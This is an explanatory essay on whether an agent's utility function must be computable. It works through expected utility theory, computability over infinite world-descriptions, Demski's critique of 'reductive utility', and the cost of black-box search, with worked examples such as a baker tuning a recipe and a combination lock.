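# Must an agent's utility function be computable? Evaluation, black-box search and the physical implementation of utility

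## Utility functions, computation and the origin of the question

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind choices. Its orthodox version describes an agent, usually a person but possibly an animal or a program, by how probable it thinks various outcomes are and how much it wants them. A utility function represents these wants by giving each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. An agent that chooses by consulting such a function seems to need some way to work out the numbers, so it seems that the function has to be computable. Abram Demski stated and rejected this argument in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020).

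### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

An agent's utilities are derived from its preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a preference as a comparative attitude, in which the agent takes one option to be more desirable than another. If there are finitely many options, the agent can rank any two of them (completeness), and the rankings never form a cycle (transitivity), then there are always numbers that reproduce the ranking. These ordinal utilities represent only the order, so it makes no sense to average them. For example, an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Relabeling the 5 as 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order, but it raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first.

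To evaluate risky choices, we therefore need numbers whose differences are meaningful. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed using lotteries to assign these numbers. For example, a traveller might prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. We then offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

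With these numbers she can choose between lotteries. The first gives her Cardiff with probability 0.8 and Amsterdam with probability 0.2. The second gives her Bangkok with probability 0.6 and Cardiff with probability 0.4. The expected utility of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

- first lottery: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80
- second lottery: 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.85

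She should take the second lottery. The zero and the unit of her utility scale were arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If Amsterdam has utility 1, Bangkok 4 and Cardiff 5, the lotteries have expected utilities of 4.2 and 4.4, so she should still take the second.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, for some utility function, exactly when its preferences between lotteries satisfy a few conditions. The ranking must be complete and transitive. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not change their order. No lottery may be infinitely better or worse than another.

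The theorem leaves open what the utility function is. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild distinguishes a mentalist reading, on which utilities are psychologically real, from a behaviourist one, on which the agent merely acts as if it were maximising something and the function is an outsider's summary of its choices. The demand for computability is most natural on the mentalist reading, since the agent may have to calculate its utilities. It still applies on the behaviourist reading because, as Lopez-Wild points out, an economist who wants to predict choices from expected utility also has to find the function and calculate with it. A proof that some suitable function exists does not help with either task.

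### What a program can and cannot do

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that one can follow mechanically, without insight or luck. In 1936 Alan Turing made this idea precise by describing an imaginary machine with finitely many internal states and a tape divided into squares. At each step the machine reads the symbol in one square, and a fixed table determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, most computer scientists accept that such machines can compute whatever any algorithm can, a claim known as the Church-Turing thesis. The machine has unlimited tape and time, so some functions count as computable even though computing them would take more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. For the same reason, no computer anyone could build can compute an uncomputable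 function.

The standard example of an uncomputable problem is the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program and input whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. If a program H could do this, a programmer could use it to write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program as input. D would use H to check whether that program halts when given its own text, then loop forever if the answer is yes and halt if it is no. Given its own text, D would therefore halt if and only if it loops forever, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Running a program can show that it halts, but if it hasn't halted yet, no general method can determine whether it ever will.

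### Computing a function of an infinite world

In the argument about utility, the input is a complete description of how everything in a world is and will be, written as an infinite string of bits. No machine can read the whole string before it answers, so mathematicians supply it on an extra tape, or "oracle", from which the machine can read any bit. The output is a real number, which may have infinitely many digits, so they ask only for approximations.

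Requiring the program to print the digits one after another would not work. Pauly's *Computability on uncountable structures* shows why, using the example of multiplying by 3 when the input begins 0.3333. The program can't safely print 0.9, because the next input digit may be a 4, which would put the product above 1. It can't safely print 1.0 either, because the next digit may be a 2, which would put the product below 1. If the 3s never end, the program can never safely print anything. Asking for an answer within 0.001 of the true value avoids this problem, since 1.000 is then acceptable whichever digit comes next.

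A utility function U is computable if there is a program F that, for every error margin ε > 0 and every world ω, reads finitely many bits of ω, prints a number within ε of U(ω), and halts. The program may decide as it runs how many bits to read, and it will usually need to read more for a smaller ε.

Here is a case that works. Let bit t be 1 if day t goes well and 0 if it does not, and let

U(ω) = the sum over t ≥ 1 of 2^(−t) × (bit t of ω).

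A good day adds 1/2 if it falls on day 1, 1/4 if it falls on day 2, and so on, halving each day. A program that has read the first n bits can compute their contribution exactly, and all later days together can add at most 2^(−n). Seven bits are enough for a margin of 0.01, because 2^(−7) = 1/128, or about 0.0078. If the world begins 1011001, where 1 marks a good day, the program prints 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/128 = 0.6953 and halts. The true value cannot exceed 0.7032, whatever happens from day 8 onwards.

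This was possible because the far future counts for less and less. Any computable function on infinite strings must be continuous, meaning that a long enough finite beginning of the string fixes the function's value to any desired accuracy. *Approximate Axiomatization for Differentially-Defined Functions* (2025) explains that, in the parallel case of functions of real numbers, this is because the machine can read only a finite part of its input before producing an output. A preference that a button be pushed on some day, no matter which, is not continuous, so it is not computable.

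The definition is lenient in that it gives the program the world as input. Finding out what the world is like, or will be like, is a separate problem, so a function can be computable in this sense even if no agent will ever see more than a small part of the string it depends on.

### Evaluating, comparing, choosing

"Using" a utility function can mean at least three things. Evaluating an option means obtaining its value, exactly or within a stated error. Comparing two options means judging which is better, with or without a value for either. Choosing means ending up with one option out of all those available. An agent can have one of these abilities without another, even when the function is computable, but they tend to be treated as a single ability in the argument for computable utility.

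With the utility function of the good days, evaluating each world is easy, but no program can name, for every pair of worlds, one that is at least as good as the other, even if it may name either in a tie. Suppose the two worlds are identical. Whatever number of bits the program has read when it answers, there is another pair of worlds with those same bits in which the world it didn't name is better. The program would give the same answer for that pair, and it would be wrong. More generally, the sign of a real number is not computable, as Boche, Pohl and Poor (2025) recall in *Iterative Optimization of Multidimensional Functions on Turing Machines under Performance Guarantees*, and comparing two options exactly would amount to computing the sign of the difference between their values. *Computability Models* (2022) likewise lists "greater than" and "less than" among the relations that are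 not computable in the oracle model.

The problem arises only with ties and near-ties. If an agent estimates the utility of both options to within 0.01 and takes the one with the higher estimate, its choice is at most 0.02 worse than the other option, which for most purposes is as good as comparing the exact utilities.

In the other direction, values can sometimes be computed from comparisons. The traveller's 3/4 for Bangkok came from comparisons alone, and Lopez-Wild proves a general version. If an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, and if a program can list everything the agent strictly prefers to a given simple lottery and everything it ranks strictly below that lottery, then a program can compute a utility function for the agent. The assumption is strong because it requires orderly preferences over every possible lottery. An agent that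 can compare only the few options in front of it does not meet it.

Whether an agent can compute its best option depends partly on how many options it has. With a short list, it can evaluate every option and accept a small error. But the options may form a continuum, such as every possible way of dividing a budget. For a computable continuous function on a bounded box of options, Boche and colleagues report that a program can always compute the best *value*. A program can also compute the best option if only one attains that value, but if several do, there may be no program that can compute any of them. *Computability of the Optimizer for Rate Distortion Functions* (2025) credits Specker with the result that a computable function can have uncomputable optimisers. In *Computability of Optimizers*, Lee, Boche and Kutyniok (2023) prove that for several well-known problems from artificial intelligence,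 finance and information theory, no Turing machine can even approximate the optimiser to within a certain constant error.

The impossibility concerns locating the exact best option. An agent can still find an option whose value is within ε of the best, because a computable continuous function on a bounded box comes with a known limit on how fast it varies, so the agent can evaluate it at the points of a fine enough grid and pick the best of those. Still, the results show that a computable utility function does not guarantee a computable best choice. The dispute over Demski's argument is about whether an agent can choose sensibly by a utility function it cannot evaluate.

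### Where the argument comes from

Demski published his post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. It began, he writes there, as a thought about the research agenda of Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI alignment. The word "orthodox" in the title is serious. Demski means to stay close to standard expected utility theory and to reject only one way of understanding it, which he calls reductive utility. The view has three tenets:

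1. An agent's beliefs are about worlds, and a world is, more or less, one possible physical configuration of the universe.
2. The agent's preferences are given by a utility function from worlds to real numbers.
3. That utility function is computable.

The first tenet is that there is some basic stuff, such as quarks or vibrating strings, and a list of logically independent statements about it that together determine everything. Demski lets the advocate add facts about where in the universe the agent is located. Marking each statement true or false gives the infinite bit-string in the definition above.

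Under the second tenet, utility can depend on things the agent never observes, unlike in standard reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the rewards it receives. But utility cannot depend on anything outside the physical description. If there are moral facts, the function has to derive them from the physics. If the agent cares about beauty or consciousness and the world is made of quarks, the function must contain a detector for each, defined over quarks.

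Demski briefly gives reasons for the third tenet. The agent has to be able to use U in its computations. He says this is especially appealing if one pictures U as a black box, a function whose structure is hidden and which the agent can optimise only by searching through inputs. He asks how an agent could use U without being able to evaluate it, and how a brain could implement an uncomputable U as an actual module. He adds that the requirement seems modest, and that it is hard to say what it would mean for a computable agent to have uncomputable preferences. Partway through the passage, he writes in a parenthesis, "If you don't think this sounds very convincing, great!"

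So the best-known statement of the argument comes from an opponent, Demski, and is only a few sentences long. He recalls seeing the view laid out and defended only in face-to-face conversations. He grants that he may be attacking a straw man, though he expects that many people hold a good part of the assumptions. His own proposal, which draws on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, assigns expected values directly to events and doesn't use worlds. A reviewer of the post agrees that tying preferences to fundamental physics is a problem, but doubts the complaint about computability and asks whether anyone needs an uncomputable utility function.

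The three tenets are not equally controversial, and the third is restrictive only because of the first. If U only had to score a finite set of options, each with a value that a program could approximate, U would be computable, because the program could contain a table with one entry per option. Computability excludes things a person might plausibly want only when the inputs are infinitely detailed worlds.

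## The argument that a usable utility function must be computable

Demski leaves the steps of the argument implicit. Written out, they are:

1. The agent's reasoning is computation, so a program could work out anything the agent works out.
2. The agent chooses by using a utility function U in that reasoning.
3. To use U, the agent has to obtain its values, exactly or within a stated error.
4. Therefore a program can obtain the values of U for the inputs the agent gives it, which means that U is computable on those inputs.

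People rarely dispute that the agent's reasoning is computation. Lopez-Wild thinks that humans, other animals and any algorithms that count as agents are most likely computable, and he considers this assumption permissive because it doesn't limit time or memory. He then defines a computable agent as one whose probability and utility functions are computable, which makes the argument's conclusion part of a definition. The argument itself is meant to derive that conclusion from the premise that the agent's reasoning is computation, together with two others: that the agent uses U, and that using U means obtaining its values.

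Even if the premises are true, they don't quite show that the utility function is computable in the full sense. That definition requires a program that works for any error margin above zero, whereas an agent needs only enough accuracy to make its decisions. For example, take the utility function of the good days from the previous section, and add a bonus of 0.001 if anyone ever pushes a certain button. No program can evaluate the new function to within 0.0001 in every world, because it would have to determine whether a button that nobody has pushed yet will ever be pushed. But a program that ignores the bonus can get within 0.01, which is enough for an agent that never needs finer distinctions.

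### Use, origin and relative difficulty

Demski asks how an agent could use U without being able to evaluate it. This argument from use assumes that using U requires obtaining its values. That assumption is hard to avoid if the agent can optimise U only by black-box search. It is less obvious if the agent knows something about how U is built, or can tell which of two options is better without scoring either.

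Readers of the post have defended computability in other ways. In the argument from origin, an agent's utilities seem to come from its own judgements about what is better than what. If its reasoning is computation, it can't make uncomputable judgements, so nothing could give it an uncomputable utility function. This argument relies mainly on the premise that reasoning is computation, together with the new premise that judgements fix utilities. It doesn't require the agent to consult U.

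The argument is weakest where it moves from computable judgements to a computable function. A judgement as easy to state as "I want the button pushed on some day, and I don't care which" can pick out a function that no program can compute. Lopez-Wild's theorem, described in the previous section, justifies this move for agents who have orderly preferences over every possible lottery and whose strict preferences a program can list. Stating a wish about the button doesn't supply anything like that list.

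The argument from relative difficulty is that judging an outcome is usually easier than finding the action that leads to it. A Go player can judge a finished board by counting, but finding a move that preserves a winning position in the middle of the game is much harder, and even strong players have to guess. Similarly, people usually seem to know what they want better than they know how to get it. So if some part of a decision is uncomputable, we should expect it to be working out which action leads to which outcome. Evaluating an outcome that is already in front of the agent should be tractable.

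This makes the premise about obtaining values more plausible, because the agent has to evaluate only finished outcomes. But it is a generalisation from examples, and Go is a favourable one because the board has only 361 points and the game ends. The infinite worlds in Demski's definition have no last day, so there is never a finished outcome to evaluate.

### What the utility function is

Whether any of this applies to an agent depends on what we mean by its utility function.

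Suppose first that U is a quantity the agent calculates with when it deliberates. Then the argument from use applies directly. Lopez-Wild's example is Bayesian cognitive science, which models planning, vision and motor control as forms of expected utility maximisation. Researchers in this field assume that the agent, or some part of its mind, has access to an explicit representation of probability and utility. If a person's motor system weighs up utilities every time she reaches for a cup, it has to compute them, even if she isn't aware of the calculation.

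Many decision theorists use "utility function" to mean an observer's summary of the agent's preferences. Lopez-Wild quotes the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage, who held that individuals behave "as if they calculated and compared expected utility". On their view, the hypothesis should be judged by its predictions, whether or not anyone calculates. Lopez-Wild also quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who writes that no sensible person should propose expected utility maximisation as a decision procedure. Joyce asks only that a third party who knew the agent's preference ranking could represent the agent as maximising expected utility. Such an agent might not use U at all, so the premise that it chooses by using U fails.

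Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give two examples of how far a representation can be from the facts. In the first, we can represent a bank's cash machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, though it isn't one. In the second, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes, an expected utility maximiser, all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences, understood as dispositions to act, unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but still acts to keep her safe. An observer who derives a utility function from his preferences will get the old Holmes's function, which no longer describes anything in his head. We therefore can't infer anything about the computations in Holmes's brain from the existence of that function.

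A utility function can also be a standard of success that someone applies from outside, as in Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's theory of bounded optimality (1995). In that theory, the best agent for a given machine, environment and utility function is the highest-scoring program the machine can run. The program doesn't have to contain the utility function. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) sets up games with a similar structure. Each player chooses a Turing machine to play for it, and the game's utility function scores the player on what the machines do and how much computation they use. The framework's only restriction is that the players' strategies are computable, so the utility function doesn't have to be.

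The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also treats the principle of maximising expected utility as a standard. The principle settles which acts a rational agent chooses, given its beliefs and desires, but not how it arrives at them. Calculating can even make an agent do worse by this standard. Suppose turning left has an expected utility of 10 and turning right 8, and working this out lowers the agent's utility by 1. An agent that calculates first and then turns left ends up with 9, so it would have done better to turn left straight away. Habits and plans often lead to the best act with almost no effort.

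Outsiders may have their own reasons for wanting a computable function. The economist of the previous section wants to calculate predictions, and an engineer may want to grade programs. An uncomputable function would hinder them, but it would not change how the agent behaves. An observer's function may also be computable, as it is under the conditions of Lopez-Wild's theorem, but then it is computable because of the structure of the preferences rather than because the agent needs to use it.

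### Could a brain compute only an approximation?

Someone might accept that the brain can compute everything it uses and still deny that the person's utility function is computable. On this view, the quantity in the brain only roughly approximates what the person wants. People are far from perfect judges of how desirable things are, and they have no reason to think their wants are computable just because life would be simpler that way.

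Gaps of this kind occur in everyday life. Meacham and Weisberg point out that many people who know cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off the desk. People also give in to temptations they know are against their interests. If what moves a person can differ this much from what she wants, then perhaps she wants something uncomputable and her brain approximates it as well as it can.

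The argument from origin suggests a reply, which is to ask what makes the other function hers. If she would regret leaving the room, the evidence that she wanted to stay is her own later judgement, which her brain also computes. So we have corrected one computable quantity with another, and have found no evidence of an uncomputable one.

I think this reply puts the burden in the right place, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a person's reflection may never be complete. Suppose that every evening she judges whether her world is one in which the button gets pushed. She answers no until she sees a push, and yes from then on. Each judgement is easy to compute. In every possible world her judgements eventually stop changing, and from then on they are correct. But if nobody ever pushes the button, she can never know that her judgement is final. If what she wants is determined by the judgements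 she would settle on, then her utility function is uncomputable even though the process of judgement that produces it is computable.

### What the agent gives the function as input

The argument shows at most that U is computable on the inputs the agent gives it. These inputs are models of the world stored in the agent's finite memory, not whole worlds.

*The Domain of Your Utility Function* sets out an argument that starts from a similar observation. The outside world can affect your decisions only through the state of your mind, so the input to your utility function must be a state of your mind rather than a state of the world. The argument concludes that people can choose only between anticipated experiences, never between external consequences. That doesn't follow, since a state of mind can represent something outside the mind, such as the number of living humans. But one can accept the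 claim about inputs without accepting that conclusion.

If the inputs to the utility function are the agent's own models, the function is trivially computable. A memory of N bits has 2^N possible states, so it can hold at most 2^N different models, and a program can look up their values in a table. Such a table exists whether the agent cares about beauty, the far future or the button, because each entry is just the number the agent attaches to that model. The computability requirement therefore excludes no such agent. The same argument applies when the inputs are worlds, if the universe contains a finite number of bits.

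If worlds are infinite, the computability requirement does exclude some preferences. But an agent never has an infinite world to evaluate, so it is hard to see why it would need to obtain the value of U for one. This is the main difficulty for the argument from use, because its premises are plausible only for finite models, where the requirement excludes no preferences.

An advocate could reply that an agent's memory isn't fixed. A person can always add a detail to her picture of the world or buy another notebook, and what she wants shouldn't depend on how much memory she has. A single procedure should therefore compute U for models of every size. Lopez-Wild's definition has this form, since his algorithm takes a finite code for any gamble or event. He needs this generality because economists often define utilities on infinite sets, such as all the amounts in an interval.

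Requiring the utility function to be computable is a real constraint because there are infinitely many finite models. An agent that valued programs by whether they halt would violate it, even though each program is a finite text. But a program's value would depend on a run that may never end, so the difficulty again comes from something infinite that the agent can't inspect.

### Computable utility without computable choice

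Even if U is computable, which was meant to make it usable, an agent may be unable to choose correctly by it. *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both* gives a simple argument for this. Suppose an agent is paid more for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. An agent that always takes the best option will always answer correctly. If each question is whether a particular program halts, the agent would have to solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

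In this example, let the utility function U be 1 if the agent gets the higher payment and 0 if it doesn't, and let one bit of the world's description record which happened. A program can evaluate U by reading that bit. The agent has only two options, but it can't always compute which one leads to the world with the higher payment.

The proof that the halting problem is undecidable shows how to construct, for any particular agent, a question that the agent will fail. The question is whether a certain program halts, and that program asks the agent the same question and then does the opposite of what the agent answers. If the agent never answers, the program waits forever, so the correct answer was no and the agent has missed its payment. Some program answers any single halting question correctly, since one program always prints yes and another always prints no, but no program answers all of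 them correctly.

The essay concludes that rationality implies hypercomputation, meaning computation beyond the reach of any Turing machine. That is true of the idealised agents in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, which are certain of everything their evidence entails and so never need to calculate. A more modest agent would estimate how likely the program is to halt and give the more probable answer. It would sometimes lose money, but calling it irrational for that seems harsh. The payments are also a problem, because a computable paymaster would have no general way to confirm a correct "no" and so couldn't run this game for all programs.

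The example is still a problem for the argument from use. An agent with a computable U has to guess which action leads to which outcome, and it can act sensibly on its guesses. If guessing is good enough there, the advocate has to explain why the agent couldn't also guess at the value of an outcome. The advocate could reply, using the argument from relative difficulty, that values are easier to work out than the outcomes of actions. That would make guessing at values unnecessary in many cases, but the agent could still guess in the rest.

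### Possible computation and efficient computation

Another question in the essay is what sort of program a rational agent would choose if it had to delegate its decision to one. Halpern and Pass put their players in roughly this position, with payoffs that computation can reduce. In their opening example, you receive a random n-bit odd number and have to say whether it is prime. You get $2 for a right answer and lose $1,000 for a wrong one, or you can give up and take $1.

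If computation is free, you should always work out the answer, and there is always a program that can do it, however long the number is. But the right answer is worth only $1 more than giving up. For a large enough number, the computing power would cost more than that, and most people would give up and take the $1. Guessing is worth 2p − 1000(1 − p) dollars on average, where p is your chance of being right, so it beats giving up only if p is above 1001/1002, or about 99.9%.

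Counting computation against a player's payoff can also change which results of game theory hold. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with equal probability. Halpern and Pass deduct 1 from a player's payoff for a strategy that doesn't randomise and 2 for one that does, and the game then has no equilibrium. A player who randomises can do better by switching to the best fixed move against the opponent's strategy, because that move does at least as well as the random mixture before deductions and has a smaller deduction. If both players use fixed moves, at least one of them would do better by switching to the move that beats the other's.

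Halpern and Pass's model is limited because it penalizes players for the computation used to run a machine, but not for the computation used to work out which machine to choose. They assume that players have already learned this from experience or analysis.

An agent that has to act can no more use a computation that takes a billion years than an impossible one. Lopez-Wild accepts that if the Bayesian cognitive scientists are right, humans are limited to what can be computed efficiently. He works with computability anyway, because it is much better understood than efficiency and general enough to support philosophical conclusions. That is reasonable for a theorem about ideal agents. But the argument from use is based on what an agent needs in order to choose, and an agent needs the utility value before it has to act.

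In chess, for example, anyone who knows the rules can evaluate a finished game, and because the game is finite, a program could in principle find a best move in every position. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts Ernst Zermelo's 1913 proof that either one player has a strategy that guarantees victory or both can force a draw. Two ideal players who cared only about winning would therefore agree to a draw, or one of them would resign, before the first move. Real players still have to play the game because they can't work out the best moves in practice, even though their utility function and the best moves are computable.

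The table of finite models has the same defect. The textbook gives the example of a robot with beliefs and desires about 50 logically independent propositions, and calls that number absurdly small. The propositions have 2^50 possible combinations of truth values, or about 1.1 quadrillion, and without further assumptions the robot needs a probability and a utility for each. Storing them at eight bytes per number would take about 18 petabytes. With 100 propositions there are about 1.3 × 10^30 combinations, and a machine that read a billion entries per second would need about 40 trillion years to go through the utilities once.

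The robot can store far fewer numbers if its utilities have some structure. If it cares about only 20 of the 50 propositions, it needs 2^20 utilities, or about a million. If each of the 20 also contributes to the total independently of the others, it needs only 40 numbers, one for each proposition when true and one for each when false, and it can add up the ones that apply. Both savings depend on knowing how U is structured. A robot that could only submit worlds to U and read off their scores could not tell that either saving was available.

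## Utility as a black box optimised by search

In Demski's black-box picture, an agent can only submit options to U and read off their scores. Engineers often work under the same restriction, for instance when the score comes from a long simulation or a wind-tunnel test and nobody has a usable formula for it. Their algorithms all repeatedly propose an option, obtain its score, and keep it if it is the best so far. The algorithms differ in how they choose what to propose next.

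### Four ways to search

Suppose a baker wants the best combination of oven temperature T, in degrees Celsius, and baking time t, in minutes. Her customers rate each loaf by a rule that she doesn't know:

U(T, t) = 100 − ((T − 205)/5)² − ((t − 32)/2)²

The best loaf therefore bakes at 205 °C for 32 minutes and scores 100, but she can learn this only by baking loaves and asking for ratings.

The simplest method is random search. *Global optimization methods* describes it as testing a number of inputs, spread evenly or at random, and taking the one with the best result. The baker might try 180 °C for 40 minutes (59 points), 230 °C for 30 minutes (74) and 210 °C for 46 minutes (50), and keep the second recipe. She doesn't use the results of earlier loaves to choose the next one to try.

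Hill climbing starts from one option and makes small changes, keeping those that raise the score. From 230 °C and 30 minutes, the baker lowers the temperature to 220 °C, which raises the score from 74 to 90, and then to 210 °C, which raises it to 98. At 200 °C the score is still 98, so she stays at 210 °C and changes the time. At 32 minutes she scores 99, and smaller temperature steps then take her to 205 °C and the full 100 points. Hill climbing finds the best option here because the scoring rule has only one peak. If her customers liked a quite different, slow-baked loaf even more, the search would have stopped at the nearer peak. Simulated annealing, a variant of hill climbing, sometimes accepts a worse option, with a probability that falls during the run, which gives it a chance to leave a low peak.

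An evolution strategy moves a group of options together. The baker starts with a central recipe of 220 °C and 38 minutes and bakes six random variations on it. The three best are 215 °C for 34 minutes (95 points), 210 °C for 34 minutes (98) and 205 °C for 40 minutes (84). She averages these three to get a new centre of 210 °C and 36 minutes, which would score 95, compared with 82 for the old centre. Then she bakes six variations on the new centre. Many versions also widen the spread of the variations while progress is fast and narrow it near a peak.

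Bayesian optimisation suits cases where each test takes a lot of time or money. The optimiser keeps a statistical model of U, which gives a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty for every untested option, and uses it to choose the most worthwhile test. Suppose a baker's best loaf so far scored 90. The model predicts 88 for recipe A, with a standard deviation of 1, and 80 for recipe B, with a standard deviation of 10. If the errors follow a normal distribution, B has a 16% chance of beating 90 and A has only a 2% chance, so the baker should test B despite its lower predicted score. The optimiser then adds B's score to the model and updates the predictions for similar recipes.

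### Why the optimiser needs the scores

All four methods get information about U only from its scores. If two utility functions give the same score to every option the optimiser tests, it will make the same choice under both, however much they differ elsewhere. If U never returns a score, the optimiser can still choose an option, but the choice cannot depend on U.

So the argument from use is sound for an agent of this kind, which has no other way to use U.

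But the optimiser needs only rough scores for the finitely many options it tests. Hill climbing and the evolution strategy use only the order of the scores, so they could run on comparisons alone, which a later section covers.

A search can also handle an evaluator that sometimes runs forever, by setting a time limit and rejecting any option whose evaluation exceeds it, but this can change the goal the agent effectively pursues. Suppose the agent wants a button pushed on some day, no matter which, and its evaluator simulates a plan day by day and reports success when it reaches a push. With a time limit, the agent rejects every plan in which the push comes too late for the simulation to reach it. It then behaves like an agent that wants the button pushed before a deadline, which is a different, computable goal.

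### The case for the picture

A search method that treats the utility function as a black box can be used with any utility function. The baker's four methods would work equally well, unchanged, for tuning an engine or designing an aerial. A programmer can also change the goal without changing the rest of the agent. If the programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's scores, the same search that looked for winning moves will look for losing ones. This is convenient for designers, who can build separate parts to model the world, score outcomes and search, and any improvement to the search helps with every goal. These parts resemble decision theory's division between an agent's beliefs, desires and choices.

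Many problems have solutions that are easier to check than to find, which also supports this picture and is what we would expect from the argument from relative difficulty. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, asks whether n stones with whole-number weights can be divided into two piles of equal weight. Anyone can check a proposed division by adding up the two piles. But 50 stones can be divided in 2^49 ways, or about 560 trillion, and the general problem is one of the NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows an efficient method. When solutions are hard to find and easy to recognise, proposing candidates and checking them is a natural way to proceed, and the checker is the one part the agent can't do without.

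### Trying many options and acting once

Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of process. A selection process can try any option, gets feedback on each, and is judged only by the option it finally outputs. Earlier trials don't affect how good later options are. The baker, who can throw away a bad loaf and start again, is in roughly this situation. A control process acts in the world and follows only one path, as does someone who marries or launches a rocket. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and steering but only one flight, so every turn matters and determines which turns remain possible. *Control vs Selection* adds that if you had a device that could teleport you to any point in space and back, you could find the same target by selection.

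Being able to repeat an option is not enough for selection. A gambler facing slot machines with unknown average payouts can return to any machine, and his earlier pulls don't change the odds. Demski still counts this as control, because the gambler wins or loses real money on every pull and must weigh what he might learn from an unfamiliar machine against what he expects from the best one so far.

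An agent with one life in one world is a controller. It never submits a world to its utility function, sees the score and tries again. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make a related point in *Embedded Agency* about agents that are part of their environment. Traditional models assume that the agent is outside the environment and has a known function from its actions to outcomes, but an agent inside the environment has no such function to query.

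A controller can, however, build a model of the environment and search inside that. A chess program has only one real game to play, but before each move it tries out thousands of continuations in memory, where a mistake only wastes time. Demski says that putting a search inside a controller is the best way we know to build powerful controllers. We can judge the plan it chooses by how good it is according to the model, or by how well things go when the agent carries it out. If the model is wrong, a plan can be perfect by the first standard and fail by the second. Demski compares confusing the two standards to confusing a map with the territory.

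The search also doesn't need the true utility function, U. A chess program can't work out best play in practice, so it looks some way ahead and scores the positions it reaches with a rough evaluator that stands in for U. The black-box picture therefore requires a function the agent can evaluate, but that function may be a crude proxy for what the agent or its designer wants.

Other controllers contain no search. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is too cold, without comparing alternatives, and Demski suggests that a guided missile may steer by explicit formulas. He orders the possibilities by how hard it is to evaluate an option. If evaluation is very easy, an agent can check every option and output the best. As evaluation gets harder, the agent has to choose its tests more cleverly. If evaluation is impossible, it has to try to output a good option without testing any, though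 it may have other information about U, such as its source code. Demski doesn't guarantee that this will go well. But a utility function that no program can evaluate falls under this last case, where the agent is still trying to do well by U.

Source code can be better than any number of queries. A commenter on the essay describes an optimiser that takes the formula for a function with a single peak or trough, differentiates it and solves for where the slope is zero. If the baker's customers had told her their rule, she could have seen that both squares are zero at 205 °C and 32 minutes, and so worked out the best temperature and time without baking any test loaves.

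Demski doesn't think he has drawn the line between selection and control exactly. He counts natural selection as selection, yet it runs in the real world and has no final output. Another commenter objects that natural selection can only modify organisms that already exist, and that an organism's fitness depends on what evolved before it. Demski also considers whether selection and control are two ways of analysing a process rather than two kinds of process. Both analyses are useful for a chess program, for example.

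### What it costs not to see inside

An earlier section noted that an agent can get within any error ε of the best option by testing the points of a fine enough grid. Nesterov's lecture gives the price. Let an option consist of d quantities, each between 0 and 1, and suppose the agent knows that changing each of them by at most h changes U by at most L × h. The number L is the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steep the function can be. Any method that only reads off values, and that guarantees an option within ε of the best, then needs on the order of

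(L/2ε)^d queries.

For L = 2 and ε = 0.01, the expression in brackets is 100. Searching over one quantity takes about 100 queries, over two 10,000, and over three a million. Searching over ten takes about 100^10, or 10^20, queries, or about 3,200 years at a billion queries per second.

Nesterov proves this with an imaginary opponent, called a resisting oracle, who makes up the function as the search goes along. The ten-dimensional cube can be divided into 100^10 cells, each with sides of 1/100. Whatever option the agent tests, the opponent answers 0. If the agent stops before it has tested every cell, the opponent can announce that the function is 0 everywhere except in one untested cell, where it rises to a peak at the centre. The centre is 1/200 from the cell's edge, so a function with L = 2 can rise there to 2 × 1/200 = 0.01. This function is consistent with all the opponent's answers,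 and the agent missed its peak. The same argument applies however the agent chooses its tests. In the worst case, the best method is to test the centre of every cell.

Few real goals have a utility function that is flat except for one tiny spike. If the agent knows that U has a simpler shape, the search can need far fewer queries. If U is concave, so that it has no dips or separate peaks, and each query also returns the slope at the tested point, Nesterov shows that a method which keeps stepping uphill needs about (L/ε)² × r² queries, where r is the distance from the starting point to the best option. If the search starts in the middle of the ten-dimensional cube, r² is at most 2.5, so with the same L and ε, 40,000 × 2.5 = 100,000 queries are enough. The search still treats U as a black box, but anyone relying on the result must already know that U is concave, which they can't learn from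 a list of scores.

A simpler example is a combination lock with ten dials of ten digits each, where utility is 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it doesn't. There are 10^10 combinations, and a failed attempt rules out only the one just tried. At one attempt per second, a burglar might need 317 years. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, he can test the dials one at a time, which takes at most 100 trials, or less than two minutes.

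The burglar knows in both cases that the lock has ten separate dials, but this doesn't help him until he can get information about one dial on its own. The search is hopeless if the score reports only complete success. It would also become easy if the score gave credit for each part, for example by displaying the number of correct dials. Turning a dial to its correct digit would then always raise the display by one, so hill climbing would open the lock within 100 trials.

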